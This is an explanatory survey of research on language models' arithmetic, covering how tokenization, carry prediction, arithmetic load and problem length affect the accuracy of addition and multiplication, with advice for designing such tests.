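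*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested whether accuracy depends on the direction in which digits are grouped into tokens. Users of OpenAI's models can send only text, not tokens, so Singh and Strouse put commas into the numbers. No token contains both digits and a comma, so the commas forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right. The test had 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, and each prompt included eight solved examples. In the March 2023 versions of the models, adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

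Their example of 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows why commas could help:

| | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| With commas | 8 / 302 / 080 | 3 / 529 / 456 | 11 / 831 / 536 |
| Without commas | 830 / 208 / 0 | 352 / 945 / 6 | 118 / 315 / 36 |

With commas, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens in the same position: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. Without commas, the first two tokens are 830 and 352, which add up to 1182, or 1183 with the carry. That is too long for one token, so the model has to write 118 and start the next token with the 3. This puts the 3 and every later digit of the answer out of line with the digits they came from.

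This problem arises only when the sum has more digits than either operand. In a larger set of 1,300 sums, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with and without commas when the sum was as long as one of the operands. When the sum was longer, its accuracy without commas was 8.25%. Apart from a few invalid replies, every wrong answer in this group had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit falls in the second token, like the 3 in the example. The model's next-token probabilities suggested that it was choosing almost at random among the ten digits.

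Singh and Strouse tested two other possible reasons why commas helped. One was that commas might make the numbers look more like those in the training text, but a space, a full stop, "$" or "#" in the same places worked about as well. The other was that commas add tokens, which give the model more computation. But adding tokens without changing the grouping, by placing separators after every three digits from the left or by adding extra spaces, did not restore accuracy. When the model first rewrote the problem with commas and then answered, it did almost as well as when the problem already had them. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less.

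The effect was weaker in a later version of GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models may still show it. Separators do not always help. When Dalton put a vertical bar between all the digits of the operands and explained the notation in the prompt, the accuracy of the final version of Olmo 3 dropped from 85.9% to 56.3%.

GPT-5 also splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and Bie and colleagues found that it makes fewer mistakes when the operands' length is divisible by three. A nine-digit number fills three tokens exactly, while a ten-digit number leaves a single digit in a fourth token, so GPT-5 seems to make more mistakes when some tokens are shorter than the rest. The spillover that caused errors in GPT-3.5 cannot explain this pattern by itself, because the sum of two random numbers of the same length is one digit longer about 60% of the time, whether or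 not that length is divisible by three.

The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell every three digits. Anthropic's token-counting service showed that Claude uses one token for every three digits, plus one for any left over. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit, showed no such pattern.

Models that use single-digit tokens still tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, and that mixing token lengths removes some of the benefit. Longer tokens could plausibly help because they leave fewer positions to align, since a 99-digit number is 33 tokens for GPT-5 and 99 for Gemini. But these models differ in many other ways, and only training the same model with different tokenizers would show whether token length causes the difference.

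### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues propose a more specific explanation for carry errors. Under their lookahead rule, the model predicts a carry from the next column alone, and guesses if that column's digits sum to 9.

For 147 + 293, looking one column ahead is enough to find the first digit. The tens digits, 4 and 9, sum to 13, so there is a carry to the hundreds whether or not the units produce a carry. The first digit of the sum, 440, is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry to the hundreds depends on the units, and a model that looks only one column ahead has to guess between 3 and 4 for the first digit.

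To test this, the researchers wrote 100 three-digit sums for each of five carry patterns and measured how often two open models got the first digit right.

| Example | Tens digits | Do the units carry? | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | Sum to less than 9 | No | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | Sum to less than 9 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | Sum to more than 9 | No | 100% | 99% |
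| 246 + 155 = 401 | Sum to 9 | Yes | 77% | 81% |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | Sum to 9 | No | 71% | 86% |

The errors are almost all in the last two rows, where one column of lookahead is not enough.

But the rule can't be strictly true, because the models do too well in those two rows. A model that used no information from the units column could not distinguish the two patterns, so it would average 50% across them. For example, if it always carried, it would get the first row right and the second wrong. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma 83.5%, so both must have used some information about the units.

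The researchers also trained probes to read the answer's digits from the models' internal activity as the models wrote the first digit. The probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers take this to mean that the models ignore the units. However, a model only needs to represent whether the units carry, which it could do without representing the units digit itself.

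Adding more numbers makes carries harder to predict, because a carry can then be larger than 1. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28. The carry from the units could be anything from 0 to 3, depending on the units digits, so the carry to the hundreds must be 2 or 3. Here it is 3, and the total is 901. Without an example, Gemma got 96.5% of two-number sums completely right but only 37.6% of four-number sums.

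When four numbers are added, the researchers' formula predicts 87.8% accuracy on the first digit. With one solved example in the prompt, Gemma got 90.7% and Mistral 81.4%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula assumes that the model guesses with equal odds whenever the carry is uncertain. With four random digits in the units column, some carries are much more likely than others. A model that used only the tens column but always chose the more likely carry would get about 95% of first digits right. Looking one column ahead is therefore compatible with a wide range of scores on these sums.

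Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, and it got the first digit right in at least 99% of sums for every carry pattern. The researchers therefore tested it on six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens. It did well when the carry into the first token came directly from the hundreds column. When the carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111382 + 111634 = 223016, accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. The test included no matching problems in which the hundreds digits summed to 9 and received no carry, so accuracy could also have dropped because the model assumes no carry whenever those digits sum to 9.

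Singh and Strouse found a similar weakness between tokens. When the numbers had commas, GPT-3.5 got 25 of the 1,300 sums wrong. In 24 of those answers, the last digit of a token was off by one. This is the digit that a carry from the next token changes. In both studies, models seem to handle carries well within a token but less well between tokens.

Baeumel and colleagues tested neither larger models in the same families nor other operations such as subtraction. They measured direct answers, whereas a reasoning model can work out all the carries before it writes the first digit of its answer, so there is no reason to expect its errors to follow the same pattern.

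The lookahead account also does not predict every close-carry error in *AI-rithmetic*. Bie and colleagues included the incoming carry in their column totals, while Baeumel and colleagues counted only the two digits. All four middle columns below are close carries in *AI-rithmetic*, but only two would force a model with one column of lookahead to guess.

| Problem | Sum of the two tens digits | Carry from the units | Total | One column of lookahead |
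|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 + 146 = 498 | 9 | 0 | 9 | Has to guess |
| 352 + 149 = 501 | 9 | 1 | 10 | Has to guess |
| 352 + 139 = 491 | 8 | 1 | 9 | Certain: no carry |
| 352 + 157 = 509 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Certain: carry |

With random digits, about 19% of columns are close carries. The two digits sum to 9 in about 10% of columns, and the other two cases make up the remaining 9%. If a model's errors occur only where the digits sum to 9, that supports the lookahead account. If errors are equally common in all four cases, the model is more likely to be slipping when a total is close to 10. The published charts combine these cases, but anyone with the problems and answers can separate them.

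### Choosing the sums and recording the columns

A size sweep should include every length in its range, because round lengths can be misleading for a model that groups digits in threes. Of Mohsenvand's five lengths, 30 and 300 are divisible by three, 10, 100 and 1,000 leave a remainder of one, and none leaves a remainder of two. If a model did better at 300 digits than at 100, a tester could not tell from this sweep whether grouping was the reason. With a budget of 1,000 problems, testing ten at each length from 1 to 100 is more informative than testing a hundred at each of ten round lengths. The tester can then combine neighboring lengths to reduce noise, and separately compare lengths that leave different remainders when divided by three. An average over ten neighboring lengths, like the one Bie and colleagues drew through their data, removes almost all of a pattern that repeats every three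 digits.

The test should include operands of different lengths, because people often add such numbers and a model may have trouble lining them up. The tester should also record whether the sum is longer than both operands, since this separated GPT-3.5's good results from its terrible ones.

The sum of the two digits and the incoming carry are worth storing separately for each column. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies how models represent sums internally, also separates them. The number of carries in a problem is not a good substitute for these values. Singh and Strouse found no clear relation between the number of carries and accuracy, and Dalton found that accuracy did not fall steadily as chains of carries got longer.

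Random sums also contain very few long cascades. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition circuits directly into the weights of small Qwen2.5 models. In all ten sessions, the resulting models got all 3,000 random sums right, with operands of 1 to 30 digits. Yet the agent reported that the circuits could fail on a run of five to eight columns summing to 9, depending on the session. On average, 3,000 such sums contain about 0.3 runs of five or more of these columns, and about 0.0003 runs of eight or more. A perfect score on random sums is therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks this weakness.

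Testers can fix this by writing some problems in pairs. For example, 44445 + 55554 is 99999, while 44445 + 55556 is 100001. The prompts differ in only one digit, but the answers differ from the first digit on, because a carry in the last column affects every column before it. Such pairs can be built at any length. If a pair counts as right only when both answers are right, then always assuming a carry, or never assuming one, scores zero.

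*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) notes that digit-by-digit scores can hide errors that occur together, which is another reason to use exact match for the main score. The tester should still keep every full reply, because sorting errors into misalignments, close carries and runaway answers requires the digits.

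## Testing multiplication as the workload grows

The number of digits is a fair measure of the work in addition, but it can be badly misleading for multiplication. To find 4000 × 3000, we only need to know that 4 × 3 = 12 and add six zeros. To find 4738 × 3926 on paper, we need to work out 16 single-digit products, carry between them and add four lines to get 18,601,388. Both problems use four-digit numbers, so a test with many round numbers will make a model look better than a test with random numbers of the same length.

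### Arithmetic load

Balter and colleagues measure the work with a quantity they call arithmetic load:

C = (total digits in both operands) × (non-zero digits in both operands)

| Problem | Total digits | Non-zero digits | Load C | Single-digit products without a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 36 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 4000 × 3000 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| 12345 × 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 5 |
| 592 × 392 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 9 |
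| 4738 × 3926 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 16 |
| 47381 × 39264 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 25 |

If both operands have n digits and no digit is zero, C is 2n × 2n = 4n², exactly four times the number of single-digit products. In every other case the ratio is higher, so C overstates the work. This is why 4000 × 3000 has the same load as 47 × 36, and 12345 × 6 the same load as 592 × 392. C also doesn't count carries. It is 36 for both 111 × 111, which has no carries, and 999 × 999, which has many. Balter and colleagues call C an imperfect proxy, but they found that measures that count carries and other intermediate steps predicted accuracy only slightly better.

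### Where accuracy falls to 50%

In April 2026, Balter and colleagues reported results on 10,000 multiplication problems. They presented each problem as typed text, as an image and, where the model allowed it, as audio. For each model and format, they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0% as the load grows:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C))

A higher β₀ means better accuracy on easy problems, and a more negative β₁ means accuracy falls faster as the load C grows. The curve crosses 50% where β₀ + β₁C = 0. For GPT-5.4 with typed numerals, β₀ is 11.0759 and β₁ is −0.1614, so the curve crosses 50% at a load of 11.0759 / 0.1614 = 68.6.

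The same two numbers give the accuracy at any other load. For three-digit operands without zeros, C is 36, the exponent's sum is 11.08 − 5.81 = 5.27 and the accuracy is 99.5%. For four-digit operands, C is 64, the sum is 0.75 and the accuracy is 68%. For five-digit operands, C is 100, the sum is −5.06 and the accuracy is 0.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore goes from almost always right to almost always wrong as the operands grow from three digits to five. Two testers could correctly publish scores of 99% and 1% for the same model if one used only three-digit numbers and the other used only five-digit numbers.

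The curves for typed numerals give these values for the six models:

| Model | Load at 50% | C = 36 | C = 64 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 90% | 21% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 86% | 18% | 0.3% |

These percentages come from fitted curves, not counts of correct answers. Load accounts for 64% of the variation in GPT-5.4's results but only 38% in Qwen3-VL-235B's, so the curve is less useful for predicting which problems Qwen3-VL-235B will get wrong.

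Changing the format usually moved the curve only a little. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell to 50% at loads between 52.6 and 54.0 whether it received numerals, number words, images or audio. GPT-5.4 did almost as well with typed number words as with typed numerals, falling to 50% at a load of 67.9 with the words. Problems like "four thousand seven hundred thirty-eight times three thousand nine hundred twenty-six" are surely much rarer in text than the same problems in numerals, so the similar results are some evidence that the models calculate the answers instead of recalling them.

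Some models multiplied less accurately when the problems were shown as images of number words. GPT-5.4's 50% load dropped to 60.6, and Grok 4.20's dropped from 69.9 to 50.8. But when asked only to read the problems, the models were right more than 99% of the time in every format.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing from the table because it made no mistakes up to a load of 100, so there was no drop in accuracy to fit. The researchers extended the range to 400, and its accuracy began to fall at around 360. One problem with that load is 1632178320 × 5683473970, where the two numbers have 20 digits in total, 18 of them non-zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro took more than an hour per format, while the other models took minutes, and it wrote at least ten times as many tokens. It was therefore almost certainly working through the problems at length, which partly explains why it ranked above the other models. Six months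 later, the best models in Mohsenvand's test correctly multiplied pairs of twenty-digit numbers, which have a load of 1,600 if they contain no zeros.

### What an accuracy of 50% can hide

Suppose a model gets half the problems right at a given workload. It might have an even chance on every problem, or it might always solve one half of them and never the other. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated attempts at each problem.

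*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on additions and multiplications with one to ten digits. There were 50 problems for each size, and each model tried each problem 32 times. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed widely in how many problems they solved at least once.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.5 and K = 32, that is practically 100%. If a model instead always fails on the same half of the problems, the share it solves at least once stays at 50% however many attempts it makes.

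Giving the model the same problem several times helps to separate the explanations for errors. Random slips should appear in some attempts and not others, while a heuristic that gives the wrong answer to a problem should do so nearly every time. The tester has to use a temperature above 0, because at 0 the model would repeat its reply.

### Direct answers from small open models

In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems. The prompt was just the problem, such as "47 × 36 =", and the model could write at most ten tokens, too few to show intermediate steps. The problems included every pair of numbers with up to two digits each, plus random samples of larger problems, up to three digits by four.

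| Model | Accuracy on all problems | Wrong tens digits that were correctly odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The overall accuracies depend heavily on the mix of problems. In 53% of the problems, both operands have at most two digits. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of those right, compared with 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers.

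Gemma's results by size allow a check on arithmetic load:

| Digits in the operands | Load without zeros | Gemma-4-E2B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 16 | 40% |
| 2 and 3 | 25 | 18% |
| 2 and 4 | 36 | 11.6% |
| 3 and 3 | 36 | 2.6% |
| 3 and 4 | 49 | 0.8% |

Two-by-four-digit and three-by-three-digit problems have the same load and take 8 and 9 single-digit products, but Gemma was more than four times as accurate on the two-by-four problems. The samples had 1,000 and 3,000 problems, so chance can't explain the gap. One possible reason is that a column of a three-by-three product can contain three single-digit products, while a column of a two-by-four product never contains more than two. Evaluators should therefore record the length of each operand as well as the load.

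At every size except the largest, accuracy was also highest on problems without carries and lowest on problems where more than two columns produced a carry. The largest size had too few problems without carries for a comparison. For example, 40 × 22 = 880 has no carries, while 99 × 55 = 5445 has three. But problems without carries also tend to have smaller digits and more zeros, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of carries.

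### Wrong digits that are correctly odd or even

Many addition errors are close-carry errors, which occur where a small disturbance would change a carry. Bolton and colleagues tested whether multiplication errors also cluster in such places and found that they don't. For Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products, a model of close-carry errors fitted worse than a flat line.

They found instead that 92.7% of the 3,542 wrong tens digits Qwen3.5-2B wrote had the right parity, meaning that they were odd when the correct digit was odd and even when it was even. Only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity, so random errors would have it 44.4% of the time. Sato's Qwen2.5-32B made an error of this kind when it answered 1006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29, with a 0 in the tens column instead of an 8.

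A missed carry of 1 would make the digit wrong by one and change its parity, so it can't explain most of these errors, but a heuristic might. The last digit of a product and the parity of its tens digit depend only on the operands' last digits and on whether their tens digits are odd or even. For instance, 34 × 29 = 986 and 14 × 9 = 126 both end in an even digit followed by a 6, because the operands' last digits are 4 and 9 in both products, and their tens digits are odd in the first operand and even in the second (counting the tens digit of 9 as 0). That makes 20 possibilities for each operand and 400 for the pair. The exact tens digit depends on the last two digits of each operand, which makes 10,000 possibilities for the pair, so a model could plausibly learn a rule for parity long before it learned one for the digit.

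Only the Qwen models showed the pattern. Llama normally treats up to three digits as one token, so the researchers also tested it with spaces between the digits, but its errors stayed at chance. They suggest that Llama and Gemma may have been too inaccurate for a pattern to appear, and that Qwen's internal representation of numbers may preserve parity more reliably than the exact digit.

The pattern disappeared in the leftmost digits of the longest products. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one 64% of the time in the ten-thousands column and 85% of the time in the hundred-thousands column. Bolton and colleagues attribute this to accumulated carry errors, but a good estimate of the product's size would also produce off-by-one digits there. For example, 592 × 392 is 232,064. An answer of 229,511 is 1.1% too low, which was Qwen3.5-2B's average relative error, and its ten-thousands digit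 is one too low.

### First digits right, last digits wrong

The last digit of 592 × 392 is easy to find because 2 × 2 = 4, but the first digit is harder because it can depend on every partial product.

In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) found that older models did better on the hard digit. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral two solved examples and asked for a direct answer. To measure confidence in a digit, they ran the model 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its internal units switched off. The table shows the average confidence in the correct digit over ten problems of each size.

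| Model and problem size | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with all earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B, 2 × 2 digits | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2-13B, 5 × 5 digits | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, 2 × 2 digits | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, 5 × 5 digits | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

This is strong evidence that these models were not using the school method. In that method, the last digit depends on one single-digit product and the first digit depends on all of them, so errors would make the first digit wrong much more often. Instead, the models got the last digit wrong more often. Gambardella and colleagues think the models probably rounded the operands, since 600 × 400 = 240,000 gives the correct first digit of 592 × 392.

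In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) calculated how much such shortcuts can achieve. Knowing the first digit of each operand removes 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. Uncertainty here means entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a digit. Knowing both last digits removes all the uncertainty about the product's last digit. A simple rule therefore gives the last digit, but Llama 2 and Mistral often failed to use it.

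Some answers were wrong because they were too short. The product of 592 × 392 has six digits, but the most common output in the sixth position was a marker that ended the answer. Both solved examples in that prompt had five-digit answers, so the models may have copied that length. The low score for the last digit therefore partly reflects answers that ended too soon.

Supplying the correct earlier digits raised confidence in the last digit, even though the last digit doesn't depend on them. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model may detect that it has made a mistake and then keep making more. A simpler possibility is that correct earlier digits make it easier for the model to detect where the answer should end.

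### Which method the models prefer to write

In another test for a preferred method, Balter and colleagues compared three ways to multiply: column by column, as in school; splitting one operand, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36; and rounding and correcting, as in 49 × 51 = 50² − 1. After each problem, they added an opening sentence for one of the methods and measured the probability the model assigned to it. They used the two Qwen3-VL models because the test requires the probability of every token.

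On average, both models gave the sentence about splitting an operand a higher probability than the other two sentences. But this is weak evidence about how they multiply. With typed problems, the 30B model's preference was small, and the 235B model gave a neutral sentence a higher probability than any of the three. The researchers also point out that the test measures how well a description fits what the model would write, not how it calculates.

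Training the models on about 1,000 worked examples of one method made them worse at multiplication. Across all three methods, training changed whether the 30B model's answer was right in 114 of 432 cases, and 113 of those changes were from right to wrong. For the 235B model, 117 of 121 changes were from right to wrong. Training on the same style of writing without any particular method also made the models worse, so the methods themselves may not be the cause.

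### GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024

Many claims about language models and multiplication come from tests that Dziri and colleagues ran between January and May 2023. Given only the question, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew to five digits. Adding solved examples with written steps to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but not on the largest problems.

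The researchers concluded that models solve such problems mainly by matching them to calculations in their training data. Part of their evidence comes from a GPT-3 model that they trained to write out its steps. When it correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, its steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. They suspect that it had memorized many of the answers. But there are 810,000 such pairs, most of them rare in ordinary text, so it seems at least as likely that the model used heuristics.

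They also proved that if a model makes independent errors at a fixed rate, its accuracy must fall toward zero as the numbers get longer. But how long the numbers must be before this matters depends on the error rate, and later models have made far fewer errors.

By October 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, could multiply much larger numbers. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that o1 struggled with operands of more than nine digits, while GPT-4o had struggled with four-digit ones. He said a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily move on to ten digits, whereas a language model trained on up to nine digits typically can't. But there are far too many pairs of nine-digit numbers to memorize, so if o1 could multiply randomly chosen ones, its trouble with longer numbers doesn't show that it was recalling memorized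 answers.

Models have kept getting better at multiplying larger numbers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, from April 2026, the leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at four, and every model failed at 15. By June, in an informal check called *LLM Mental Math*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven test products right in all five attempts, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. That product is a popular example, so a model might have memorized it. Mohsenvand's October results on random twenty-digit numbers are much stronger evidence.

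Direct answers have improved much less, and the size at which they start to fail has risen by only a digit or two in three years. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right without reasoning, but even the leading models still fail on five-digit products unless they write out steps. Most of the progress on long products has come from models that write out their steps.

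### The under-1% result on four-digit products

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication, giving it only the problems and the answers. It got less than 1% right, and so did a 12-layer version. A widely repeated claim that the most advanced AI systems get less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right is a misreading of this result. Neither model was a chat model, and nobody prompted them in ordinary language.

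The publicity made this mistake easy to make. The University of Chicago titled its article *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, although the article explains that the result comes from models with two to twelve layers. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute wrote that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication. Bai and colleagues also wrote in their introduction that GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 90B fail at it, but they cite Gambardella and colleagues, who tested only Llama 2 and Mistral.

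Prompted chat models do far better than 1%. The curve fitted to GPT-5.4's results gives 68% accuracy for four-digit operands without zeros, and models that work through the problem at length handle much longer numbers. Size matters even among models trained for the task, and Bai and colleagues cite one with two billion weights that reached 95%.

What the small models could not learn was the middle of the answer. They learned the last two digits and the first digit early, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. To see why these are the hardest, number the digits of each operand from the right, starting at 0. Each column of the product then adds up every pair of digits whose positions sum to the column's number, plus the carry from the column before:

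sₖ = a₀bₖ + a₁bₖ₋₁ + … + aₖb₀

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

Here cₖ is the digit to write, rₖ is the carry, and any digit beyond the end of an operand counts as 0. In 4738 × 3926, the units column contains only 8 × 6. The fourth column from the right contains 8 × 3 + 3 × 9 + 7 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 89 and receives a carry of 12, which makes 101, so we write 1 and carry 10. To get that digit right, a model has to combine four products with a carry that depends on six other products.

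The two-layer model was large enough to learn four-digit multiplication. Bai and colleagues trained the same design again with the partial products written out between the problem and the answer, and removed a few more of those tokens at each stage of training until none were left. It then got 100% of four-digit products right without writing any intermediate steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that even the difficulty of combining distant digits comes from writing the numbers in a single line. When the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough.

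## Fitting the fall in accuracy with size

A logistic curve like the one Balter and colleagues fitted to multiplication describes how quickly accuracy falls, but not how the errors arise. The simplest explanation is that the model follows a correct procedure but makes occasional mistakes. If there are n steps where a mistake can occur, and each fails independently with probability p, accuracy is (1 − p)ⁿ.

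In addition, close carries are the natural candidates for risky steps. They occur in about one column in five. If a model gets 1% of them wrong and makes no other mistakes, its accuracy falls like this:

| Close carries | Typical length of the numbers | Sums completely right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 digits | 90% |
| 20 | 100 digits | 82% |
| 69 | 345 digits | 50% |
| 200 | 1,000 digits | 13% |
| 500 | 2,500 digits | 0.7% |

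Such a model has the right rule for every column and applies it correctly 99% of the time even in the hardest columns, but it almost never gets a 2,500-digit sum right. So failure on long inputs is not evidence that a model lacks a procedure.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

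n = ln s / ln(1 − p)

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model can complete 69 steps at a 50% success rate. With an error rate of 0.5%, it can complete 138. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the length the model can handle, though the improvement would hardly show up in a test of short sums.

### Where the first error falls

Bie and colleagues tested whether close-carry errors are independent. They selected sums, typically 75 digits long, with exactly 15 close carries, and kept only those that the model got right or got wrong through a close-carry error. For each model, they chose the p that matched its share of wrong answers.

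With p fixed, the formula predicts where the first error should fall, reading from left to right. The chance that the first error comes after exactly i correct close carries is p(1 − p)ⁱ, a geometric distribution. For example, if p is 5%, then among sums with fifteen close carries, 5% should have their first error at the first close carry, 2.4% should have it at the fifteenth, and 46% should have no error.

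The observed positions were often close to the prediction, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. The main mismatch was at the last close carry, where several models made fewer errors than predicted. The researchers note that this fits a general rise in accuracy on the lowest digits.

Because p was fitted to the same sums, only the positions of the errors test the formula, and only for one number of close carries. The test also leaves out misalignments, which made up most of the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

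### The accuracy cliff

To find out whether p stays the same as problems get longer, we have to compare lengths. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, did this with three tasks that repeat one operation N times:

- In letter replacement, the model moves each letter one place along a short alphabet. With the letters A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB.
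- In addition, both numbers have N digits.
- In the third task, the model multiplies two strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum physics. It applies a small table to each pair of symbols, such as X × Y = iZ, and keeps a running product of the factors, such as i and −1.

The tests covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all without code execution or web access. Not every model was tested on every task. Each prompt contained ten new problems, and most lengths had ten prompts, or 100 problems per length. The results form 19 curves, each for one model on one version of a task.

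Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed, which the researchers call an accuracy cliff. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, each extra step would reduce accuracy by the same proportion. In a revised version of the paper, the researchers compared this constant-rate formula with several that allow a cliff, using a score that penalizes extra parameters. The constant-rate formula fitted much worse on all 19 curves.

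Their main formula is

accuracy = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

Here β₀ is the error rate per step on the shortest problems, and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each extra unit of length. In a problem of length N, the error rate per step is β₀αᴺ⁻¹. If α is 1, the rate is the same at every length, and for small error rates the formula is practically the same as (1 − p)ᴺ. The fitted values of α were between 1.003 and 1.10. A value close to 1 can still have a large effect on long problems, since growth of 2% per digit makes the error rate per step about seven times as high after 100 digits.

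The next table compares two invented models that both get about half of their 100-digit sums right. One has a constant error rate of 0.69% per digit, and the other has β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02.

| Digits | Constant error rate | Growing error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 71% | 88% |
| 100 | 50% | 49% |
| 150 | 35% | 6% |
| 200 | 25% | almost 0% |

In the real addition tests, accuracy fell to 50% at 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude Sonnet 4, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4. Letter replacement has no carries, but with a 13-letter alphabet, accuracy fell to 50% at 21 letters for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for Claude Sonnet 4. The models may have done better at addition because their training included much more of it.

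The paper also gives a shortcut for the position of the cliff, 1 + ln(1/β₀)/ln α, but this is the length at which the error rate per step would reach 100%. For the invented model above, the shortcut gives 350 digits, although accuracy falls to 50% at about 100 digits. Finding the 50% point requires solving the full formula.

Results from splitting long problems into pieces are further evidence that the error rate depends on length. If the rate were constant, splitting would not help, because the pieces together take as many steps as the whole. Hou and colleagues had models split Pauli strings, multiply the pieces and combine the results. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash often combined correct pieces wrongly, and splitting clearly helped it only when the researchers ignored errors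 in the running product of factors. They did not try splitting with addition.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Bie and colleagues found errors that look independent, while Hou and colleagues ruled out independent errors at a constant rate. Both can be right if the error rate, p, depends on the length of the whole problem but is the same at every position within it. Sums with 15 close carries have similar lengths, so p would be nearly the same in all of them, and the first errors would follow a geometric distribution. The first errors in much longer sums would too, but with a higher p.

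If the error rate instead rose from left to right within each answer, first errors would come later than the geometric distribution predicts. The shortage of errors at the last close carry is evidence against this. Bie and colleagues have answers for every length from 1 to 100 digits, so they could fit p separately to sums with 5, 10 and 20 close carries to check whether it grows with length.

The studies also count different errors. Hou and colleagues counted every wrong answer, so accuracy could fall sharply because misalignments become more common in longer numbers, even if the error rate on close carries stayed the same.

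Putting ten problems in one prompt might also contribute. Sinha and colleagues had models update a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the conversation. The more wrong totals they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, except for Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which were unaffected. Within a single answer, this effect can't lower exact-match accuracy, because the first uncorrected mistake already makes the answer wrong. In a batch, however, mistakes in early answers could cause mistakes in later ones, and longer problems would produce more early mistakes.

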